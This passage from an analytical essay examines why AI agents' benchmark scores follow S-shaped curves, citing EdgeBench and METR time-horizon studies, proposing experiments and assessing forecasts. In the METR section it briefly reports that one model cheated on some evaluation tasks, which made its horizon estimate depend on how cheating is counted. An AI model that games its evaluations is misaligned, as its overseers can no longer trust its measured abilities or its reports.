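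One study fitted a log-sigmoid to the share of theorems solved at least once, as a function of the number of attempts. The fitted ceiling was 7% higher than with reinforcement learning alone. Removing the last 30% of the data lowered this ceiling by only 1.6%. However, the share can never fall, and repeated attempts would raise it to some extent even if the model learned nothing.

Their experiments with parts of the system removed say more about feedback than the curve does:

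- When they froze the Conjecturer, the Solver soon mastered the kinds of problems it wrote, and the supply of useful ones shrank. The system still beat reinforcement learning alone but solved fewer theorems than with a Conjecturer that kept learning.
- Without the Guide, the Conjecturer wrote many more solvable problems, yet the Solver proved fewer of the original theorems. The problems had become long and convoluted, with conclusions nearly ten times the usual length.

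Letting the two copies improve together therefore helped only while the Conjecturer's problems remained relevant. The fitted ceiling was 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without it. Bailey and colleagues treat differences below 1.1% with caution, so this one is only slightly larger than the uncertainty of the fits.

A model can also improve itself without any self-reinforcement. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, consider a model that writes several answers, picks the best one by its own judgment and trains on it. They compare the model's uncertainty about an ordinary answer with its uncertainty about the answer it picks. The gap between the two, G, drives improvement. Training lowers both uncertainties, but the first falls faster, so the gap closes:

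dG/dt = −k(G − G_∞)

Here k is a constant and G_∞ is the gap that remains at the end. Both uncertainties approach their limits exponentially, as under the law with headroom alone.

Sun and colleagues call their model phenomenological, meaning that they chose its equations to describe the process and did not derive them from the update rule. Exponential curves fitted ten rounds of training with an R² above 0.9. In one case, a small model's accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 30% to 45%. But even if the uncertainty U decays exponentially, accuracy need not approach its limit exponentially. If accuracy varied as e^(−U), the form Fogelson and colleagues assume for the loss, it would follow a Gompertz curve, which is S-shaped if U starts above 1.

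They also gave the models a fixed number of answers from a stronger model, all in the first round, spread evenly over the rounds, or all in the eighth. The timing changed final accuracy by only 0.5 to 2.2 percentage points. If early gains had strongly sped up later ones, giving the answers early should have had a clearer advantage.

### Training steps and log compute

The logistic equations for two-layer networks and the natural gradient use ordinary training time, but the fits use the logarithm of compute. For the 100,000-hour run, a logistic curve in ordinary compute with the same midpoint and the same slope there would have made 99.8% of its gain by 50,000 GPU-hours, compared with 93% on the fitted log-sigmoid. The search argument for agents doesn't obviously resolve this mismatch, because a training step samples a fixed number of answers rather than working through ever longer lists of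 candidates.

The plain policy gradient comes closer, since its tail already falls as a power of training time. Differences in how quickly skills or problems are learned can also stretch the S-curve, as they can for agents' tasks. Neither explanation requires the logarithm to be the natural measure of time.

Each training step takes more GPU-hours as models learn to write longer answers, so compute doesn't grow in proportion to steps. When Cheng and colleagues refitted their curves against steps instead of GPU-hours, every fitted steepness went up. In the run that included programming, the same LiveCodeBench scores gave a fitted ceiling of 48.5% against GPU-hours and 38.0% against steps.

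The start of training could help distinguish these laws. A log-sigmoid with a steepness of 1.70 starts with almost no growth, while the policy-gradient equations start with a nearly linear rise because the model already has some chance of choosing a good strategy. But the fits often leave out this period. Khatri and colleagues normally drop the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when rewards rise quickly and almost linearly, and Bailey and colleagues drop the first 100,000 attempts.

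## Evidence that would tell the mechanisms apart

An average curve cannot show whether finished work speeds up the rest of a task, but changing what an agent has to work with can. Three accounts predict different results:

- Mutual help: finished score units raise the hazards of the missing ones.
- Independent units: some units are harder than others, none helps another, and the agent keeps each one it finishes.
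- Repeated sampling: each attempt is a fresh draw of a whole solution, and the score is that of the best draw so far.

| Experiment | Mutual help | Independent units | Repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long run against the best of several short ones | Long run wins | Long run wins | Tie |
| One long run against all units found in the short ones | Long run wins | Tie | Short runs win |
| Give the agent some finished units | Others fall faster | No change | No change |
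| Take finished units away | Others fall more slowly | No change | No change |
| Two runs of one task, one slightly ahead early on | Gap widens at first | Gap narrows | Gap narrows |
| Use only units of equal difficulty | Still a log-sigmoid | Exponential approach to the ceiling | Depends on how attempts vary |
| Add similar new units late in a run | They fall faster than the first ones did | Same pace as the first ones | Same pace as the first ones |

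### Continuous runs and restarts

*EdgeBench*, from ByteDance Seed, reports the experiment in the first row. Opus 4.8 attempted each of 17 tasks in two ways. In one, it worked continuously for 12 hours and kept its files and feedback. In the other, it made six separate two-hour attempts from scratch, and only the best one counted. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 points and the best of six averaged 36.1.

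Repeated sampling predicts that six two-hour runs will score the same as one 12-hour run, because six small batches of independent draws are as good as one large batch. The continuous run scored 6.9 points higher, which is evidence against repeated sampling. But independent units of work also predict a higher score for the continuous run, because it keeps every unit it finishes, whereas only the best of the six restarts counts.

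A hand calculation shows that independent units, which don't help one another, could produce the whole gap. Suppose each task has 30 equal units, each with a constant hazard drawn from an exponential distribution, and the midpoint is 0.83 hours, the hand-fitted value for Opus 4.8 on the full benchmark. With a ceiling of 46 points, a continuous run would average 43.0 after 12 hours, a single two-hour run would average 32.5, and the best of six two-hour runs would average about 36.2. These are almost exactly the reported scores, but the match isn't evidence for independence because the number of units was chosen to fit the best-of-six score.

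A fairer baseline is the union of the restarts, meaning every unit that at least one of them finished. If a unit has a constant hazard λ, the chance that it is still unfinished after 12 continuous hours is e^(−12λ), which equals (e^(−2λ))^6, the chance that all six two-hour attempts miss it. If units are independent and have constant hazards, the continuous run and the union should therefore finish the same number of units on average, however much the units differ in difficulty. Suppose six attempts at a task with 100 hidden tests each pass about 50, and together they pass 70 different ones. Mutual help between units isn't needed to explain a continuous run that also passes 70, but a score of 85 would need some further explanation.

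That explanation could be the time it takes to get started. *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that write control programs for robots, comparing one long session with the best of three sessions a third as long. On the hardest family of simulated tasks, the long session lasted two hours and each short one 40 minutes. GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini-3.6-flash typically had their first success after 21 and 36 minutes, and they scored 1.6 and 2.8 points higher with three short sessions than with one long one. The other three models typically needed about an hour or more for their first success, and they scored 5 to 24 points lower with the short sessions. One of them, Kimi-k3, submitted a program in only 10% of its short sessions, compared with 68% of its long ones.

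A continuous run goes through this start-up period once and six restarts go through it six times, so the continuous run would beat the union of the restarts even without any mutual help. Opus 4.8 earned about three quarters of its 12-hour score on the full benchmark in the first two hours, which suggests that start-up was not the main problem in *EdgeBench*, though it could still matter on individual tasks. Varying the length of the restarts would help to test this, because a fixed start-up time takes up a smaller share of a four-hour attempt than of a one-hour attempt.

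The union can also be too strong a baseline. *Fork-and-Flush* (Cai, Ziakas and colleagues, 2026) ran the same agent eight times on one programming problem and got final scores ranging from 68.3 to 100.0. Each run mostly refined the kind of solution it started with. If an early choice of approach prevents a run from finding some units, several restarts will together find more units than one long run, even if finished units help one another within each run. A tie with the union would therefore not rule out mutual help.

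In *Fork-and-Flush*, short runs had a slight advantage even without the union. Over 13 tasks, the best of four short runs averaged 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.47 for one run with the same total budget. Two of the tasks came from *EdgeBench*, and the best of four did better on both. Tan and colleagues also found that four parallel agents beat a single one on three of four tasks at equal cost.

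The comparison can even change direction between benchmarks. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks. Two half-length runs beat one full-length run by 2.5 points on AutoLab, a set of research and engineering tasks, but lost by 7.3 on FrontierSWE, a set of software tasks. Part of the reason is that about two thirds of the AutoLab runs ended because the agent quit, typically after a third of the allotted time, so a fresh attempt could use the time left over. *EdgeBench* prevents agents from stopping early, so its own comparison doesn't have this problem.

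Ranking runs by their best attempt tests for repeated sampling in a way that doesn't depend on how the task is scored. If attempts are independent and equally long, an eight-hour run beats a separate two-hour run 80% of the time, because it makes four fifths of all the attempts and each is equally likely to be the best. *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Liu and colleagues that compared coding agents with an independent-sampling reference. The agents at first improved faster than sampling would, then fell below it as their sessions grew, so neither repeated sampling nor steady mutual help describes a whole session.

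### Finished work and memory

A continuous run keeps both its files and its conversation, and the restart experiment removed both. Other experiments have separated them.

*EdgeBench* reports an experiment on 14 tasks in which the agent began a new conversation at least every two hours instead of continuing one session for 12 hours. It kept the same workspace and a file of notes and feedback. GPT-5.5 averaged 43.4 points this way, compared with 42.6 in one continuous session, and GPT-5.4 averaged 27.6 compared with 26.1. Losing the conversation therefore did not lower the average score when the files were kept. Results on individual tasks varied widely, however. GPT-5.5's score rose from 38.5 to 62.2 on a groundwater problem but fell from 72.4 to 52.6 on a compiler task.

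Cai and colleagues found a clearer benefit from periodically clearing the conversation while keeping the files, which raised the average across 11 tasks from 0.45 to 0.55.

Records of earlier attempts can still help if the agent can look them up. In *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) changed one part of an agent's memory at a time, starting every version from the same weak solution. In the basic version, the oldest attempts dropped out when the prompt was full. Giving the agent a short digest of every attempt and letting it reopen some in full improved results by an average of 8.6%, while a single running summary of older attempts improved results by only 0.3%.

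The mutual-help account fits these results because it attributes the benefit to finished units, which are stored in the workspace. But independent units are stored there too, and an agent that loses its files loses those units whether or not they were helping.

### One run in detail

*EdgeBench* supports its account of cumulative progress with GPT-5.5's gravitational-wave run. Over 12 hours and 224 submissions, the best score rose from 42.8 to 67.0, with 27 improvements of at least 0.1 point.

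The agent earned 42.8 points, almost two thirds of its final score, with its first valid submission, before it had received any score from the judge. It gained the remaining points in uneven steps.

| Part of the run | Submissions | Improvements | Share that improved the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting the analysis to work | 11 | 3 | 27% |
| Locating and aligning the signal | 40 | 7 | 18% |
| Calibrating the black holes' motion | 17 | 5 | 29% |
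| All other submissions | 156 | 12 | 8% |

If finished parts made later ones easier, one might expect the success rate to rise at first and then fall as less room for improvement remained. The rate does not rise steadily here, but the phases differ in kind and the numbers are small.

The component scores are more informative. After the run's largest jump, which came from calibrating the black holes' motion, the agent raised its score for the waveform at the Hanford detector from about 47 to 95. That component has a weight of 0.15, so the improvement accounts for the whole 7.2-point rise in the total, from 59.7 to 66.9. In both gains, one component improved while the others barely moved. The main exception came when the agent recentred its analysis on the merger, which looks more like one change affecting several components than like one finished component helping another.

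A single run can show that some later work depends on earlier work. For example, there is no score to improve until a program writes the required files. But a single run can't show how much the earlier work sped up the later work, because nobody ran the same agent without it. Researchers could save the workspace at hour 4 and start 20 copies from it, 10 with the recentred analysis and 10 with the old one. If the recentring helped with the calibration, the copies that have it should finish the calibration sooner.

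### When one run gets ahead of another

Economists faced this problem in unemployment data. People who were out of work last year are more likely to be out of work this year. Unemployment itself may have damaged their prospects, or their prospects may already have been worse. James Heckman called the first explanation state dependence and the second heterogeneity.

The order of events can help separate the mechanisms. Suppose someone is out of work in two of three years. If people differ but each person's chance of being out of work never changes, "out, out, in" is as likely as "out, in, out". If being out of work one year raises the chance of being out of work the next, "out, out, in" is more common.

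Zheng and colleagues made a related comparison for agents, between runs of the same model on the same task at the same elapsed time, which removes differences between models and between tasks. Improvements bunched together. Each doubling of the time since a run's last improvement multiplied the odds of another in the next short period by 0.74 on FrontierSWE and by 0.92 on AutoLab, though the uncertainty interval for AutoLab just included 1, meaning no effect.

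Bunching alone is weak evidence for mutual help, because it can have other causes. Two runs of the same model can follow different approaches, one of which keeps producing improvements, and a single insight can solve several parts of a task in quick succession. Mutual help more specifically predicts that a run with more finished units should have a higher hazard for each missing unit.

Suppose that, in two runs of the same task, the first has found 10% of its units and the second 5%. Under the logistic equation, the ratio of their odds stays the same, so when the second run reaches 30%, the first will be at about 47%, and the gap will have grown from 5 points to 17. If the units are instead independent and equally difficult, the first run will be at about 34% by then, because its early lead was luck and it has fewer units left to find. The comparison is less useful above half the ceiling,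 because the gap narrows under either account as the runs have less room to improve.

In the data of Zheng and colleagues, gaps between runs narrowed. A run that was 10 points behind gained 2.4 more points than the leader over the next tenth of the time budget on AutoLab, and 3.0 more on FrontierSWE. Among runs with scores between 10 and 70, the trailing run still gained more, but by only 1.3 and 1.1 points. The leading run was not clearly more likely to improve in the next interval. These results count against strong mutual help on the two benchmarks, at least over the part of the curve that the data cover. They don't rule it out below the midpoint, because each task's ceiling is unknown and agents may reach half of it within the first hour.

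Peyton Young, another economist, studied the same problem for the spread of innovations. In a 2009 paper, he asked how to recognise contagion when people also differ in how readily they adopt something new. He looked for features of the adoption curve that each explanation allows or rules out. One is the hazard of adopting divided by the share of people who have already adopted. If the population is well mixed and nothing else changes over time, contagion can never make this ratio rise, because the people who are easiest to persuade adopt first and those who remain are harder to persuade.

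For agents, a rising ratio of hazard to finished share would rule out the simple version of mutual help, in which each finished unit contributes separately. It would suggest that units need several others at once, or that something outside the model is speeding up the work. A constant ratio is less useful because, on a logarithmic clock, both the logistic equation and independent units with exponentially distributed hazards produce it.

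### The timing of attempts

Yin and colleagues looked for signs of learning in the length of time between attempts. They followed people or organisations through a series of failures in three data sets: 776,721 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, the records of 58,111 start-ups, and 170,350 terrorist attacks.

In all three data sets, the last failure before a success was better than the first, which would not be expected if success were pure luck, though the evidence was weaker for start-ups (p = 0.06). Long series of failures were more common than luck predicts, whereas they should be rarer if everyone learned from failure. This doesn't show much by itself, because long series would also be more common if some people had a better chance than others on every attempt.

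For people who eventually succeeded, the time between failures shrank roughly as a power of the number of failures so far, but it didn't shrink for those who never did. The two groups already differed at the second failure, although their first attempts had been equally good. Yin and colleagues explain this by the reuse of components, since someone who keeps the good parts of a grant application has less to rewrite next time.

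Researchers could apply the test to agents by recording how long each submission takes and how much of the previous one it reuses. Shorter intervals with improving quality would count against repeated sampling, in which every attempt takes the same time. They wouldn't show that improving one component helps improve the others, because Yin and colleagues' model produces the same pattern with independent components. For example, reusing a good budget saves the time needed to write another but doesn't improve the research plan.

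Intervals can also shrink because an agent has given up. In Tan and colleagues' runs on a processor-optimisation task, single agents produced no new candidate in 532 of 763 turns. In all but one of those 532, the agent read at most one file and said it had reached a plateau. The hazard per hour would fall during such a stretch even if the remaining units were no harder to find. Researchers should therefore report hazards per serious attempt as well as per hour.

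### Giving and taking away finished units

The most direct test of self-reinforcing progress would be to choose some of the agent's missing units at random partway through a run and fill them in with working solutions copied from other runs.

An agent that receives 20 finished units has more time for the others, so it may finish them faster even if the units don't help each other. The control group should therefore be excused from the same 20 units without receiving their solutions. The graders could drop those units from its task. The first group should then finish the remaining units faster than the control group if the finished units help, and equally fast if all units are independent.

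Under the logistic equation, the effect would be large enough to detect. When a run goes from 20% to 40% of its units, its hazard of acquiring each missing unit doubles. A 10% chance of acquiring a given unit in the next hour would become 19%. Distinguishing these two probabilities reliably takes about 240 missing units in each group, or more if units in the same run tend to be acquired together. A few tasks with hundreds of small tests, repeated over several runs, would be enough.

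Existing experiments come close to meeting these conditions, but none does. Deng and colleagues let one model take over another's unfinished work, which changed all of the work at once. Wang and colleagues let models inherit programs from earlier tasks. Kimi-k3 failed to put a banana and a Rubik's cube in a bowl in all ten trials, but succeeded in all ten after inheriting a routine for gripping bananas. So finished work can cause later success, at least from one task to the next. But inherited work can also hurt. GPT-5.6-sol scored 46.9% with no inherited programs, 42.4% with its own and 60.6% with another model's. The influence matrix in *EdgeBench* allows only positive or zero effects, so it cannot represent the drop from 46.9% to 42.4%.

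Inherited programs helped most when a model did moderately well without them. The average gain was 12.0 points when the unaided success rate was between 30% and 80%, 3.0 below that range and 0.9 above it. This pattern resembles the x(1 − x) term of the logistic equation, but it can arise without logistic growth. Any aid that adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of success has its largest effect on success rates near 50%. Adding 0.5 raises a success rate of 50% by 12 points, one of 10% by about 5 and one of 90% by about 4.

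The reverse experiment removes finished units that should be useful, while the agent keeps the points for them. Removing the parser should slow work on the search function if the parser was helping. Removing an equally large unit that nothing else uses, such as a finished help page, shows how much of the slowdown comes from the disruption itself.

Zhang and colleagues have built much of the machinery for this. Their system stores all candidates and results outside the agents, so it can resume several versions of an experiment from the same saved state. They used it to test removing parts of the system, not finished units. In one test, parallel agents could see one another's work instead of only their own assignments. This made the result worse by 5 to 11 processor cycles when runs continued for 100 million tokens, but by 224 cycles over a full run of a billion, where a loss proportional to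 tokens would have been 50 to 110. The larger loss could mean that small setbacks compound, as they would under mutual help. It could also be larger because the full run includes the early period, when there are more cycles to save. In either case, a removal test that stops after an hour could miss most of the effect.

### Measuring unit by unit

Some experiments require only better records. If the judge stores the result of every hidden test at every submission, researchers can estimate a hazard for each unit and test whether having unit A raises the hazard of unit B, after controlling for B's difficulty in other runs.

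Suppose that after four hours, half of 40 runs have a working parser. In the next hour, the search function starts working in 10 of those 20 runs but in only 2 of the other 20. This could be mutual help, or the runs with a parser could be better overall. Comparing how often the two groups finish the help page would help separate these explanations. If runs with a parser also finish the help page five times as often, they are probably better overall. If they finish it no more often than the others, the parser more likely helped the search function. With enough pairs of units, researchers could estimate parts of the influence matrix.

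These records should start in the first minutes. The hand-fitted midpoint for Opus 4.8 is 50 minutes, but the system automatically scored the gravitational-wave run only every half hour, which would give one reading between the start and the midpoint. Scoring every two minutes would give about 25 readings without changing the agent's behaviour, because the agent doesn't see these scores. Repeated runs would show whether small early leads grow or fade while there is still plenty of headroom.

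### Changing the difficulty and the headroom

If differences in difficulty cause the S-curve, it should disappear on a benchmark of uniform difficulty. Independent units with equal, constant hazards would then approach the ceiling exponentially, taking 22 times as long to reach 90% of it as to reach 10%. For a log-sigmoid with a steepness of 1, the ratio is 81. If mutual help causes the S-curve, the ratio should stay near 81 as long as the units' influence on each other is unchanged.

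To build such a benchmark, researchers would have to measure each unit's difficulty separately, for example by giving the agent all the other units and timing how long the last one takes. Choosing units that were solved at about the same time in ordinary runs wouldn't work, because under mutual help their timing would partly reflect how much help they received. Researchers would also need a second benchmark with a wide spread of difficulties. If the units are independent, its curve should be much less steep than the first one's.

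In the last test, designers would hold back a random fifth of the units and introduce them after 12 hours, when the score has almost stopped rising, to give it room to rise again. If the units are independent, the new ones should be finished about as fast as the first ones were, with half of them done after 50 minutes for an agent like Opus 4.8. If finished work helps, the new units should be finished faster, because the workspace now contains much more of it than it did at the start.

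Applied literally, the log-sigmoid law predicts a third result. It sets the hazard of a missing unit at β·x/t per hour, so with a steepness of 1, half of the new units would still be missing almost 13 hours later. That seems implausible for units that are no harder than the first ones. Someone who accepts the search argument for logarithmic time could reply that new units restart the search, and so the clock. The experiment would therefore also test whether the slowdown late in a run comes from elapsed time or from the difficulty of the remaining units.

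These comparisons only work on a benchmark where scores can still improve. On one popular problem, packing 26 circles into a square, Zhang and colleagues found that four systems had nearly identical scores after 5 million tokens. Giving or removing finished work at that point would make no difference to the scores under any of the three accounts.

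## What these laws can and cannot forecast

A curve can forecast well even if nobody knows what produces it. Its accuracy depends largely on how much of the rise has already happened and how far ahead the forecast reaches.

### The second half of a run

*EdgeBench* tests its log-sigmoid law by fitting it to each model's average score over the first 6.5 hours and predicting the rest of the 12-hour run. The RMSE was below one point for all five models. GPT-5.4's scores drifted from the forecast, possibly because of its service interruptions.

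By hour 6 the models already had 88% to 94% of their 12-hour scores, and they gained only another 2.0 to 4.5 points, so there was little left to predict. Repeating the six-hour score for hours 8, 10 and 12 would have given an error of 1.7 to 3.5 points, so the law does beat a forecast of no progress. But so does a much cruder rule, which plots the scores at 4 and 6 hours against the logarithm of time and extends a straight line through them.

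| Model | Line's forecast for hour 12 | Actual score | RMSE at hours 8, 10 and 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 52.2 | 51.3 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.6 | 48.4 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.8 | 39.3 | 0.97 |
| GLM-5.1 | 37.2 | 37.4 | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 32.2 | 31.0 | 0.8 |

The line has no ceiling and would eventually pass 100 points, but its error also stays below one point at these three readings. The successful forecast is therefore weak evidence for the log-sigmoid law and even weaker evidence for any particular ceiling. However, the line overshoots at hour 12 for four of the five models, which is a sign of flattening.

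Forecasting was also easier because most of the models were well past their midpoints. Opus 4.8's hand-fitted midpoint is 50 minutes, so its progress had been slowing for hours when the forecast started. A forecaster who starts before the midpoint has to predict a slowdown that has barely begun.

### One run at a time

The *EdgeBench* forecast is for averages over 134 tasks. Single runs are much harder to predict. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models and curve-fitting methods could use the first 5% to 20% of a research agent's run to forecast its best-so-far score over the rest of the run. They measured skill on a scale where 1 is a perfect forecast and 0 is as good as repeating the last observed value.

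No method forecast better than simply repeating the last observed value. On 47 test tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol had a skill of −0.11 and LC-PFN, a neural network that extrapolates learning curves, had −0.08, where negative skill means doing worse than that baseline. Claude Opus 5 had −0.05 on 46 of the tasks. The uncertainty is large (GPT-5.6 Sol's interval runs from −0.45 to 0.17), so they may have a little skill. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the task description and the agent's settings increased its error by 27%.

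The same methods did far better at forecasting model training. Given the first 20% of a run, GPT-5.6 Sol reached a skill of 0.66 on smooth loss curves, and LC-PFN reached 0.62 without any information about the experiment. On the noisier rewards from reinforcement learning, the best language model reached 0.43 and the best curve-fitting method 0.13. An agent's best-so-far score stays flat for long stretches between jumps, and the language models repeatedly forecast jumps that didn't happen.

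Several runs of the same task are more informative than one. When Zhao and colleagues showed language models the first 20% of every run on a task, the models' skill at predicting the median final score rose to about 0.33, although a simple statistical baseline did equally well. The language models were better at ranking tasks by how much the agents would still gain. GPT-5.6 Sol's ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the true one, compared with 0.54 for the best other method. Such rankings are useful for deciding which tasks deserve more agent hours, even if nobody can predict when a given run will next improve.

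### Ceilings from early data

An exponential that matches a logistic curve at the very start later overshoots it by a fraction x/(1 − x) of the logistic's value, where x is the share of its ceiling that the logistic has reached. The overshoot is 11% when the logistic is at a tenth of its ceiling, 25% at a fifth and 100% at half. In practice the early gap is even harder to see, because an exponential fitted to the data will have a slightly lower growth rate, which hides most of the gap.

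The log-sigmoid has the same problem, with a power of time in place of the exponential. The table compares two invented agents. Agent A has a ceiling of 25 points, a midpoint of 6 hours and a steepness of 1. Agent B has a ceiling of 100, a midpoint of 29 hours and a steepness of 0.97.

| Time | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 10 minutes | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| 20 minutes | 1.32 | 1.30 |
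| 40 minutes | 2.50 | 2.51 |
| 2 hours | 6.3 | 7.0 |
| 12 hours | 17 | 30 |
| 72 hours | 23 | 71 |

For the first 40 minutes, the two agents stay within 0.02 points of each other, although one agent's ceiling is four times the other's. No realistic benchmark could detect a difference that small.

This example assumes that both curves are log-sigmoids. The essay *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* argues that the larger difficulty is not knowing what form the slowdown will take. It compares several S-curves that start with the same value and slope but slow down according to different rules, and their ceilings differ widely. If growth is eventually slowed by something that has no effect early on, the early data contain no information about it. For example, the first buyers of a new product may be enthusiasts whose behaviour reveals little about everyone else.

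Sometimes the ceiling is known from outside the data. An epidemic can't infect more people than there are, which leaves only the timing to estimate. An agent's percentage score can't exceed 100, but it may level off well below that.

A forecaster can also predict near-term scores accurately while knowing little about the ceiling. The two curves that fit GLM-5.1's scores have ceilings of 66.3 and 48.5, but at 72 hours they still differ by only 4 points.

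### The dispute over METR's trend

The same problem is behind a dispute about progress across model releases. METR's 2025 study found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a linear or hyperbolic one, with an R² of 0.98 on a log scale. METR also fitted a sigmoid, but its inflection point lay far in the future.

Ge and colleagues fitted a sigmoid whose inflection point had already passed. Its mean squared error on the horizons of 15 frontier models was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon, while Ge and colleagues minimised errors in the horizon itself. On their measure, a tenfold error on a one-minute horizon counts for much less than a 10% error on a five-hour one, so the result depends mostly on the last few models. They acknowledge that the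 comparison isn't fair and that they tested the curves only on the data used to fit them.

They also proposed a reason for a plateau. In their second model, a horizon is the product of two technologies:

h = γ₁·b·(1 + γ₂·r)

Here b is the quality of the base model and r is the quality of its reasoning, which counts only for models trained to reason. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. Both b and r follow logistic curves over time, with fitted inflection points in November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning. Progress would then level off unless another breakthrough arrived.

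A theorem in the paper covers a simplified version, the product of k logistic curves with evenly spaced midpoints. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, the product's growth rate is

(1 − f₁) + (1 − f₂) + … + (1 − f_k)

where f_i is how far technology i has got towards its ceiling. With five technologies, the growth rate starts near 5 and drops by about 1 as each technology matures. The product can look exponential for a while, but its doubling time keeps getting longer. METR's series did the opposite. According to *METR Time Horizons*, horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and have since grown about tenfold a year, which means doubling every 3.6 months. A product of this kind can only speed up if a new technology joins it, as reasoning did in 2024.

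Later models provide a test. In January, Cotra forecast that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Less than two months later, METR already estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives three horizon figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks, and METR considered none of them robust. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports a November horizon of about a working week for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with horizons still doubling every 3.6 months.

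| Time of estimate, 2026 | Model | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| January | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours |
| By early March | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours (interval 5.3 to 66) |
| June | GPT-5.6 Sol | 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 without those runs, over 270 if it counts as success |
| November | GPT-6 Astra | About a working week |

A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so it can never double after that. The longest horizon rose about eightfold from January to November, which a logistic curve with an inflection in June 2025 cannot fit.

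The individual estimates are rough. METR's older set of 228 tasks contained only five that take people 16 hours or more. METR (2026) found that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and calculated that a systematic error in the human completion times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. METR may also have used stronger human testers on the harder tasks. This bias could change the slope and has not been tested.

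The exponential trend also describes tasks with checkable answers better than it describes research judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

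Exponential growth in time horizons is also compatible with steady progress in ability. Nguyen and Fithian found that a task's difficulty for AI rises almost linearly with the logarithm of the time humans need to complete it, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty is nearly flat. Outside that range, each doubling of the horizon therefore requires about the same increase in ability.

### Successive curves

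Scott Alexander replied to Ge and colleagues in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He accepts that every exponential must end, but lists forecasters who expected the end too soon, such as those who predicted year after year that the growth of solar power would soon level off. He gives the airspeed record as an example of a trend that did level off. It rose through several generations of technology, from propellers to ramjets. Each generation improved quickly and approached its limit before the next replaced it, until nobody had enough reason to pay for another.

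A sum of logistic curves can describe such a history. Suppose a new technology arrives every 18 months and each adds three times as much as the one before, say 10 units, then 30, then 90. The total rises to 10, then 40, then 130, and its long-run doubling time is about 11 months. A forecaster who fitted a single S-curve just before the third technology arrived would estimate a ceiling of about 40, and the fit could be excellent. If every technology added the same amount, the total would grow only linearly. In a model that multiplies contributions instead of adding them, like the one Ge and colleagues use, each new technology only has to multiply the total by the same factor to keep growth exponential.

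In both cases, the long-run forecast depends on when the next technology arrives and how much it adds, and the curves of the existing technologies don't show either.

For cases where nobody understands the process, Alexander suggests Lindy's Law, which assumes that a trend will last about as long again as it has lasted already. If a trend is a years old, the chance that it ends within the next s years is

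s/(a + s)

If the trend began in 2019, it is seven years old, and the rule gives a 2/9 (22%) chance that it ends within two years. But the answer depends on the starting date. If the faster growth since 2024 is a separate trend, it is about two years old and the chance is 50%. The rule is a reasonable default against confident predictions of an imminent plateau, but it is little help with planning.

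### From one run to the next generation

In the frontier model, progress within a run depends on the finished work in the agent's workspace. A new AI model starts each task without that work, and its different weights can change both how much finished work helps and which score units it can reach. A plateau within runs therefore doesn't imply a plateau across generations of AI models.

*EdgeBench* measures progress across model generations separately. ByteDance Seed chose 18 tasks on which models scored similarly at the first attempt, averaging 6.9 points, so that later gains would reflect learning during the run more than prior knowledge. Learning speed is the average number of points gained in two hours, over three runs per task. It rose about eightfold in the 221 days between GPT-5-Codex (September 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026). A line through the top two models at each release gives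 a doubling time of about three months. Newer models didn't consistently submit more often, but a larger share of their submissions improved the score.

Seven months of data on 18 tasks is a narrow basis for a long forecast. The measure also can't keep doubling, because an agent that starts at 7 points can gain at most 93.

The log-sigmoid law shows what would happen as scores approached such a limit. Suppose each new generation halves the midpoint of the curve, while the ceiling stays at 50 points and the steepness stays at 1.

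| Midpoint | Score after two hours | Increase over the previous generation |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 5.6 | |
| 8 hours | 10.0 | 80% |
| 4 hours | 16.7 | 67% |
| 2 hours | 25.0 | 50% |
| 1 hour | 33.3 | 33% |
| 30 minutes | 40.0 | 20% |

If generations arrive at regular intervals, the two-hour score follows an exact logistic curve in calendar time. Agents keep getting faster at the same exponential rate, and the score levels off only because it has a fixed ceiling. An S-curve across releases on a fixed benchmark is therefore no reason to expect the underlying improvement to stop.

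If the set of attainable tasks grows instead, the logistic equation needs a moving ceiling. Let u be what AI systems have achieved and M what is attainable, with M growing exponentially at rate g:

du/dt = r·u(1 − u/M)

If r is larger than g, the ratio u/M settles at 1 − g/r, and u then grows at the same rate as M. With r = 2 and g = 1 per year, for example, the systems stay at half of what is attainable and keep growing exponentially. If M stopped growing, u would double once more and level off. Stronger feedback therefore brings the systems closer to the limit but doesn't change their long-run growth rate, which is set by the growth of the limit. If r is smaller than g, u grows at rate r and falls further and further behind M.

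### Feedback without a fixed ceiling

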